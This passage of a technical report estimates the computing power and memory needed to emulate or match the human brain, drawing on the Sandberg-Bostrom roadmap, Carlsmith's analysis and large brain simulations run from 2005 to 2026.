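The more likely features would require fairly little extra computing power. Modelling short-term changes takes one to three extra numbers per synapse. The spinal cord has 13.5 million neurons, about one for every 10,000 in the brain. Modelling glia in as much detail as neurons would multiply the memory needed by ten or more, but glial calcium signals take seconds, so the program could update glia less often. A simulated body needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and convincing surroundings a few times that, which is negligible compared with level 4 but not with level 3.

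Every feature rated "profound" is also rated "very unlikely". For quantum and analog computation, the evidence on decoherence and noise supports the second rating. For the brain's activity at the moment of scanning, Sandberg and Bostrom point to people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered after their brain activity had stopped. Their memories and personalities must have survived in the brain's structure, although a scan would probably still lose the last moments before it. The ratings are informal and have no numerical probabilities attached.

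### Turning costs into dates

To convert FLOP/s into dates, Sandberg and Bostrom extended past trends in the price of computing. For supercomputers they started from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would grow by one order of magnitude every 3.7 years:

FLOP/s per dollar = 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((*t* − 2008)/3.7)

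Here *t* is the year. For ordinary computers, which had improved more slowly, they started from 2.33 × 10^6 FLOP/s per dollar in 2007 and assumed a tenfold increase every 6.4 years.

The roadmap states that these dates are for a budget of $1 million, but this is true only of the dates for ordinary computers. By its formula, $1 million would have bought about 10^13 FLOP/s of supercomputing in 2008. Level 4 needs 10^18, five orders of magnitude more, which $1 million would buy 18.5 years later, in 2026. The roadmap gives 2019, which is the right date for a budget of $100 million. The other supercomputer dates also fit $100 million.

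| Level | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 10 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

If level 4 really needs 10^19 FLOP/s, its dates move back by a further 3.7 or 6.4 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that a human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. The supercomputer trend supports this even after the correction. The trend for ordinary computers supports it only for a project with a budget of about $1 billion, which would reach level 5 in 2049.

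### What $1 million buys in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the best-value AI chip performs 3.6 × 10^12 "bit-operations" per second per dollar. If this unit counts each operation once for every bit in the numbers it uses, $1 buys about 2.25 × 10^11 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and $1 million buys about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

| Level | FLOP/s needed | Cost of the chips at this price |
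|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^15 | $4,400 |
| 4, as printed | 10^18 | $4.4 million |
| 4, as its factors multiply | 10^19 | $44 million |
| 5, recalculated | 1.2 × 10^21 | $5.3 billion |
| 5, as printed | 10^22 | $44 billion |

The computing power that $1 million buys falls short of what level 4 needs by a factor of about 4 or 44. For 2026, the supercomputer formula predicts that $1 million buys 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about three times too high. The formula for ordinary computers predicts 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about 100 times too low.

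The optimistic formula came close largely because of a shift to graphics chips, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once and are now the main hardware for training AI. Steven Ponce, who charted what appears to be the data in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), puts the best GPU in 2008 at about 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar, about 50 times better value than Roadrunner. By 2022 the best GPU offered over 5 × 10^10, a hundredfold improvement in 14 years, or one order of magnitude every seven years. GPUs therefore started far ahead but improved much more slowly than the supercomputer formula assumes. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted in 2008 that an emulation might run several orders of magnitude more cheaply on such chips.

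Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years. If this growth continues, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2030 and 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2053. Using the recalculated figure for level 5 changes the 2053 date to about 2048.

These comparisons make the hardware look better than it is. They use the chips' theoretical maximum speed, which real programs seldom reach, and 16-bit numbers, which may be too imprecise to track slow changes in synapses. They also leave out the cost of electricity and of everything that connects the chips. Memory may be a bigger problem. The roadmap estimates that level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes, and a program that read all of it 1,000 times a second would have to move 8 × 10^18 bytes every second. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, while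 access time had taken 18.9 years to fall tenfold. They warned that updating all the stored data would take longer and longer.

Affordable hardware also does not mean an emulation is near. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computers were already powerful enough for a fairly coarse emulation of a honeybee, which has 950,000 neurons. In 2020, nobody yet had a faithful model of a worm with 302 neurons.

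### The 2014 model of arrival dates

The roadmap's dates show when hardware might be ready. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience and replaced single dates with probabilities. A Monte Carlo model picks random values for everything uncertain, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs has five steps:

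1. Pick the level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, and look up the computing power it needs.
2. Pick a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely.
3. Pick a future for the price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data, and find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 when large-scale work on scanning begins, and add about ten years, give or take ten, for it to succeed.
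5. Pick how long neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This time has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

An emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Scanning work starts in 2029 on average and takes about ten years, so even unlimited computing power would not make an emulation likely before the late 2030s.

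Sandberg tried two datasets of past prices, one by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee and one by the economist William Nordhaus. He also tried replacing the S-shaped curve, which levels off, with steady exponential growth.

| Version | A quarter of successful runs by | Half by | Three quarters by | Runs in which hardware is never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
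| Nordhaus's data, S-shaped curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, given enough time |

These dates cover only the runs that produce an emulation. With Nordhaus's data, more than half of the runs never do, so the median of 2059 comes from a minority of runs. All the runs are also based on the assumptions that an emulation is possible and that the neuroscience can be done.

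Sandberg writes that the other data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically, but the exponential version makes the median 51 years later. Although it has no ceiling, it follows the slower long-term trend, while the S-shaped curves reflect the faster progress after 2000. Some of those S-shaped curves then rise impossibly high. In the main version, the 90% range for the year 2100 extends to 3 × 10^52 instructions per second for one dollar, while the Margolus-Levitin bound for the entire mass of a brain is about 8 × 10^50 changes per second.

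With Koh and Magee's data, hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of the model's successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With Nordhaus's data, neuroscience comes last in 51% and hardware in 32%. If hardware comes last, people should get plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would work first. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computing is already cheap. In a quarter of the runs where scanning or neuroscience comes last, $1 million is enough to run billions of emulations at once, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take such extreme results.

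Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and he trusts the guess about neuroscience least. Forecasters often estimate a project's duration from how long similar projects took, but Sandberg expects that by the time anyone knows which past projects brain emulation resembles, it will be too late for the comparison to help.

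## Estimates of the compute that would match what a brain does

A machine that only has to match a brain's performance can use any method that works. The brain is still useful evidence of how much computing power is enough, because it is the only system known to perform every task that people can.

Carlsmith defines a task as a relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for any one task of this kind. He excludes consciousness and personal identity from the question. If a task also needs a body, he counts only the brain's share of the work.

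He assumes that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He notes that Lucas and Penrose, among others, dispute this, but he does not argue the point.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. It resembles an emulation estimate but sets a lower standard. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that receives and sends the right signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The total has four parts:

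FLOP/s = signals at synapses + decisions to fire + learning + other kinds of signal

The number of signals at synapses is

synapses × average firing rate = (10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1 per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 per second

These firing rates are lower than those in many earlier estimates, which assumed about 100 spikes per second. Kurzweil assumed 200. Carlsmith rejects such rates mainly because the brain could not supply enough energy for them. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the energy supply of the human cortex allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. Even when he chose every assumption to underestimate the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. Recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the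 most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

In the simplest model, a spike that arrives at a synapse raises or lowers the next cell's voltage by the synaptic weight. This takes one addition, or one FLOP. The addition need not be very precise. A 2015 study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

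His higher figure of 100 FLOP per signal leaves room for Sarpeshkar's more complicated synapse, which needs 40 FLOP to model how the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. With 1 to 100 FLOP for each of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, the synapses need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Sarpeshkar's own total falls within this range. He multiplied 2.4 × 10^14 synapses by 5 spikes per second and about 50 FLOP per spike, 10 of them for learning, and got 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's lower firing rates, the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

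All these figures assume that the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse every millisecond, as in the emulation roadmap's model of spiking neurons, would take at least 1,000 times as many updates.

### Deciding when to fire

Working out when each neuron fires may take a significant share of the compute, even though the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. A synapse receives a spike about once a second at most, while a program may have to check a thousand times a second whether a neuron is about to fire. The compute needed then depends on the model of the neuron.

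| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Time covered by an update | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to one cortical neuron | about 2 × 10^7 | 1 millisecond | 2 × 10^21 |
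| Detailed model of that neuron, with many compartments | about 10^10, a very rough guess | 1 millisecond | 10^24 |

Carlsmith uses the top three rows and again gets 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks even the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are more than performance requires, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

Simpler models predict real spikes fairly well. In one test with random currents, a model with a movable firing threshold predicted 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and 82% of the spikes of another type. No model can score perfectly, because a neuron does not respond in exactly the same way each time. For cells in a salamander's retina, a three-layer network's predictions had a correlation of over 0.7 with the real responses. The cells' responses to repeated images had a correlation of about 0.8 with each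 other.

These results are less reassuring than they look. Many of the experiments use cells in a dish and inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input. A good average score can also hide an important failure. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus told Carlsmith that such scores don't account for what a signal means, so a model could score well and still fail to detect a tiger in the bushes.

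### Learning and slower signals

An estimate of the compute needed to match everything a brain does has to include learning. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to learn, but many candidates take little compute. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. This takes about twice as much compute as running the network without learning. More elaborate gradient methods take far more, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought that the brain uses them.

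Many of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, disappear and form over two weeks. Even if modeling each change took a huge number of FLOP, the compute needed per second would be small. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per signal would probably cover learning too. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a higher figure because the brain might adjust individual ion channels, which are much more numerous than synapses.

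The brain's other signals matter for performance, but Carlsmith doubts that they would add much to the total:

- Neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. A nerve ending may fire about 400 times for each packet it releases.
- Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy.
- The electric fields of active neurons shift their neighbours' voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

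Electrical synapses, where current flows directly between cells, are harder to leave out of an estimate. They pass signals continuously, so a model may have to update them at every step. With steps of one millisecond, they would take most of the compute unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses that receive one spike per second. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor, which is a weaker reason than a count would be.

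Synapses, firing decisions and learning each require at most about 10^17 FLOP/s, so together they could require up to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds heavily and estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

### How much happens in the dendrites

The most serious reason to expect a higher number is that dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. They can also produce spikes, and in one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced 5 to 10 times as many spikes as cell bodies. The energy argument for low firing rates does not establish how much computation these spikes perform.

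Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the shape of dendrites limits how much compute they can add to a neuron model. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that adding each one takes 1 FLOP, and that a nonlinear operation, such as a cut-off, takes 10. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP to add the inputs and apply one cut-off. If the inputs are divided among 10 branches, each with its own cut-off, the model needs 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, they cannot outnumber the inputs, so dendrites can increase the compute by a factor of at most about 11.

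Carlsmith points out that this limit applies to a model that adds up every input at every step. In a model that computes only when spikes arrive, 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second need 1 FLOP per millisecond, plus 10 for the final cut-off. If the program also had to update 100 branches every millisecond, the total would rise from 11 FLOP per millisecond to about 1,100. That is no more than the Hodgkin-Huxley equations require, so 10^11 neurons would still need about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range.

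A study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, which Carlsmith read before its publication, suggests that even this may be far too low. They fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each, and every layer combined signals from a short stretch of the recent past.

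The network's predictions accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. It scored 0.991 on a measure of how well it identified when the cell fired, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Carlsmith estimates that the network's first layer needs 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or 5.7 million multiply-add pairs, for each simulated millisecond. The other six layers need 3.4 million more. The total is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

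Most of the difficulty came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor. Its current depends on both the local voltage and the arriving chemical signal, so inputs that arrive close together can reinforce each other. When the researchers removed this effect, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This finding is more informative than the total because it identifies a mechanism that simple neuron models omit.

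The total is weak evidence of what a brain needs. The researchers did not show that their network was the smallest that would work. They call its size an upper limit and expect that smaller ones exist. They also required it to match the voltage and the timing of individual spikes closely, although a brain may get by with much less precision. Finally, they compared it with a model neuron that received random inputs, not with a living neuron at work.

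Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do anything difficult. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would address this point, in which researchers would train a real cortical neuron to do something their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of useful computation. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

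### A 2015 estimate of 10^21 and a reply

Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar total in a 2015 blog post by comparing each neuron to a convolutional network, the kind of artificial network then most used for recognising images. In such a network, a small filter slides over the input and combines neighbouring values. He argued that dendrites combine signals from nearby places and recent moments in much the same way, and that a dendritic spike resembles the step that keeps only the strongest value in each area. His total amounts to

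8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 steps) × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 steps) ≈ 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Dettmers regards this as a lower bound, because it leaves out learning, glia, changes in gene activity and the work of billions of proteins in each cell. He concluded that machines are unlikely to bring about a "technological singularity" this century, and later argued that ordinary computers could never reach human-level intelligence.

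Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, replied in 2021 that the formula multiplies quantities it should add. It counts operations for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. With 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, there are 2.5 million pairings. A program could instead process each synapse once, pass the results to the branches, and process each branch once, which takes about 10,250 operations.

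The formula also pairs each of the last five steps at the synapse with each of the last five steps at the branch. Byrnes would instead store the neuron's current state and update it at every step, which would remove most of the resulting factor of 25. Skipping synapses that have not fired recently would save roughly another factor of ten. Overall, he thought Dettmers's figure was about 50,000 times too high. Dividing it by 50,000 gives 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his own estimate. In December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident in the criticism than ever.

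His argument about the omitted biology is less conclusive. He points out that brains produce rhythms with circuits so intricate that neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand them, while a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code, y = sin(ω*t*). Simple code can therefore replace complex biology if one knows what the biology is for. Nobody knows this for most parts of the brain, so the example shows that shortcuts are possible but not how many there are.

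Dettmers argues that evolution would have heavily optimised an organ that uses so much energy, so engineers should not expect to do the same work with much less computation. But evolution had to build the brain from living cells, run it on about 20 watts and keep a baby's head small enough to pass through the birth canal. A design optimised under those constraints may be a poor guide to the minimum FLOP/s a machine needs.

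### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computing power the computer uses, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method, and it does not involve modelling neurons.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated its function as detecting edges and movement. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and a robot-vision program needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection. A million detections, repeated ten times a second, therefore take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

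The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear, as Carlsmith (2020) notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the full report. Deep networks that predict the retina's output more fully would need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

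The scaling factor is also uncertain, because the brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina then gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, while the deep networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his mechanistic estimate is too low, because these networks may use far more computation than the task requires, and the retina is more specialised and less able to change with experience than most of the brain.

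Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, are lower. A network called EfficientNet-B2 can sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories with about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so if the network did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

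The network does much less than the visual cortex, which also contributes to movement, prediction and learning. People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, and the network makes mistakes that no person would. If sorting pictures is 1% of the visual cortex's work, and doing it as well as a person takes ten times as much computation as the network uses, the estimate for the brain rises a thousandfold, to between 10^14 and 10^15. Both corrections are guesses, so this method is imprecise, but it offers some reassurance that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low.

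### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Large computers often spend more time moving data than calculating, and the same may be true of brains. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015, AI Impacts) therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This unit comes from a test in which a computer searches a network of points joined by lines, called edges, and is scored by the number of edges it follows each second. In the brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the edges, so a spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge.

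Grace multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the supercomputer that then held the record, had reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this estimate, the brain was between roughly equal to Sequoia and 30 times as powerful.

AI Impacts also converted its estimate of the brain's TEPS (traversed edges per second) into FLOP/s. The few computers it compared achieved about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, or about one traversed edge for every 600 FLOP. At that ratio, the estimate corresponds to about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

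This range overlaps with Carlsmith's but gives it little independent support, because both estimates start by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate. The main difference is that this one allows 600 FLOP per signal, while Carlsmith's allows 1 to 100. The figure of 600 is based on how engineers have balanced their supercomputers, not on what happens at a synapse. Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and did not check its estimates.

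The number of messages neurons exchange also puts no firm limit on how much computation they do between messages. RSA-240, a number that cryptographers published as a challenge, takes only about 800 bits to write down, but finding its two prime factors took a total of 900 years of processor time. A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. It is unlikely to factor large numbers, but this limited traffic alone does not show that its calculations are simple.

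### How confident the estimates can be

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%, partly because of the energy limit. That leaves a chance of up to 50% that the requirement lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

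Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and they disagreed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought that very simple models of neurons would be adequate. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, thought this unlikely. Carlsmith noticed that answers often depended on where people put the burden of proof. Some trust a simple model until someone shows that it leaves out something important, while others assume that the biological details matter until someone shows that they don't. He also warns that his experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

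Better data might not settle the matter either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple processor used in early home computers. They could record and alter everything in it, yet the methods did not reveal how it processed information.

Chips also show how counting parts can overstate computing power. The V100 has about 21 billion transistors and runs at about 1.5 billion cycles per second. At one FLOP per transistor per cycle, it would perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but its real maximum is about 10^14. If many of the brain's signals are similarly small steps in a larger operation, or repeat each other to overcome noise, matching the brain might take less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

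The higher figures published in 2025, such as Kurian's upper bound of 10^24 operations per second, did not come from measuring how much computation a task needs, so they are not a good reason to revise Carlsmith's range.

### Why emulation can cost so much more

Estimates for the same brain differ by up to 30 orders of magnitude, mainly because they count different things.

| What the computer must reproduce | What the estimate counts | FLOP/s |
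|---|---|---|
| Performance, Carlsmith's low end | 10^13 signals per second, 1 FLOP each | 10^13 |
| Performance, Carlsmith's high end | 10^15 signals per second, 100 FLOP each | 10^17 |
| The electrical state of every part of every neuron | 10^15 compartments, about 10^6 FLOP/s each | 10^21 |
| The movement of every molecule | 10^25 molecules, 10^18 FLOP/s each | 10^43 |

These figures could all be right. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s might match a person's work yet have only a millionth of the computing power needed to run an electrical model of that person's brain.

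## What large brain simulations have cost in practice

In October 2005 Izhikevich finished simulating a network the size of a human brain on 27 ordinary processors. The network had 10^11 spiking neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, and one second of activity took 50 days to compute, according to his account quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. If each processor, running at 3 billion cycles per second, performed one operation per cycle, a simulated second took about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP, so running the model in real time would need 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is about a third of the roadmap's printed figure for a model of spiking neurons. But Acamedia's *Large brain simulations* notes that the model had no plasticity, so its synapses never changed and it could not learn.

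### Runs from 2005 to 2025 and after

Later teams used supercomputers. One run on JUQUEEN, at Jülich in Germany, took 28.5 minutes per simulated second before programmers improved the simulation's data structures, according to R&D World. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model built at Fudan University in China with as many neurons as a human brain. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, so the run took about ten hours.

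In 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the supercomputer Fugaku. The figure for the simulation's slowdown comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), so it may be unreliable. Feng, Lyu and colleagues then simulated a human-sized network on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen (*CerebroSim*, 2026).

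| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | Spiking neurons, fixed synapses | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| JUQUEEN, before improvements | 5.2 × 10^8 | 5.8 × 10^12 | Spiking neurons | JUQUEEN | 1,710 |
| Fudan | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | Spiking neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 120 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | Branching neurons with many compartments | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 32 |
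| CerebroSim, 2026 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | Spiking neurons, fixed synapses | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Not reported |

Izhikevich's network still has the most synapses. The Fudan model has fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

Researchers at Jülich are working on a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, for the newer supercomputer JUPITER. Futurism reports that they have shown a network can scale to this size on the machine, but describes the full simulation as still to come. Future Timeline (2026) also describes the simulation as something JUPITER could support. It is therefore too early to count this simulation as a measured run.

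### From a mouse cortex to a human brain

The Fugaku run offers the best check on the roadmap's estimate for detailed electrical models, because its neurons have branches divided into compartments. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for it. If the machine kept this up for the 32 seconds that each simulated second took, the cost was

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per simulated second

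This is 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP for each of the 9 million neurons, or 9 × 10^6 for each of the 26 billion synapses. Scaling up to a human brain in real time gives

- by neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 2.6 × 10^10 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- by synapses: (10^14 to 10^15) × 9 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The roadmap's figure for this level of detail is 10^22 FLOP/s, or 1.2 × 10^21 after correction. The measured run and the roadmap's estimate therefore agree to within about a factor of ten, which is closer than one might expect for a calculation made in 2008. The mouse figure is uncertain because neurons in the mouse cortex may not be typical of those in a human brain. The human cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, which would need 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the same rate per neuron.

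A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as this model, and the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time. A real-time human version would therefore need the equivalent of about 300,000 Fugakus. The number is so large partly because the program used only about 2% of Fugaku's maximum speed.

### Why most of the arithmetic goes unused

Feng and colleagues' program ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on nodes with a theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so it used about 1% of their capacity. This is mainly because delivering a spike requires fetching a lot of data but doing very little arithmetic.

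A LineShine node can perform 15 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from its fastest memory. Suppose a synapse's target, strength and delay take up 12 bytes, and delivering a spike through it takes one addition. The node could have done 180 FLOP while it fetched those bytes, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. In practice fetching can take longer, because the neurons that receive a spike are scattered across memory. Memory speed limits large AI models less because they can use each number many times after fetching it.

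Communication between processors causes similar delays. The messages that carry spikes in Feng and colleagues' model average 357 bytes, while network links usually need packets of several thousand bytes to reach full speed. If 8,000 bytes are needed, messages this small use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. The program therefore bundles messages going the same way. Because real signals take time to travel along nerve fibres, a spike is not due until 76 steps later on average, so the program can send it across the network while the processors do other work. These methods improved performance by 59% to 262% over a standard way of exchanging messages.

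Adding processors does not always help. When Feng and colleagues ran half a brain on 9,216 nodes, they got 93% of the speed-up they would have had if communication took no time. On 18,432 nodes this fell to 71%, because each node had less work to do while it waited for messages. Schons also attributes the Fudan run's slowness mainly to communication, which left GPUs waiting for data from one another.

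This imbalance has grown for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while every two years the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, that makes arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and links 29 times. A forecast based only on the price of a FLOP will therefore be too optimistic about brain simulations.

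### Saving memory by recreating synapses

Memory is a problem too. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) filled all 144 terabytes of an IBM supercomputer's memory with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 16 bytes per synapse. Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer Used to Create Giant Neuronal Network Simulation* reports that a later run on Japan's K computer used about one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) for 1% of the brain's network.

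A program can avoid storing synapses by generating a neuron's connections at random from a seed, discarding them, and generating the same ones again the next time that neuron fires. According to NVIDIA, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny used this method to run a model of a macaque's visual cortex, with 24 billion synapses, on a single GPU. Izhikevich must have done something similar, since even one byte per synapse would have taken a petabyte. In a test on 144 nodes, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 65% of the original by removing empty entries from their index of connections, and to 22% by also regenerating the synapses.

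This method works only if the synapses are random and never change. If synapses learn, the program has to store how they have changed. An emulation of a real brain would also need the connections found by a scan, which no short seed will reproduce. So the runs that save the most memory leave out the learned changes and real connections that an emulation is supposed to preserve.

### The estimates in the 2025 report

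Zanichelli and colleagues estimate hardware needs for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, slowly lose charge and fire at a fixed threshold. In the other, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model can form lasting memories, and both leave out glia and the chemicals that spread between cells. The estimates also exclude the resources needed to fit a model to data, which the researchers consider too variable to estimate.

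The report finds that a single modern GPU could simulate the brain of a worm or a fruit fly, while a mouse brain would need a small cluster. For a human brain, the more complex model would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's AI data centre, which by the report's figures has 100,000 GPUs and a theoretical speed of over 10^20 FLOP/s. Schons, who co-wrote the report, estimates that a human brain would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, or some 20,000 GPUs.

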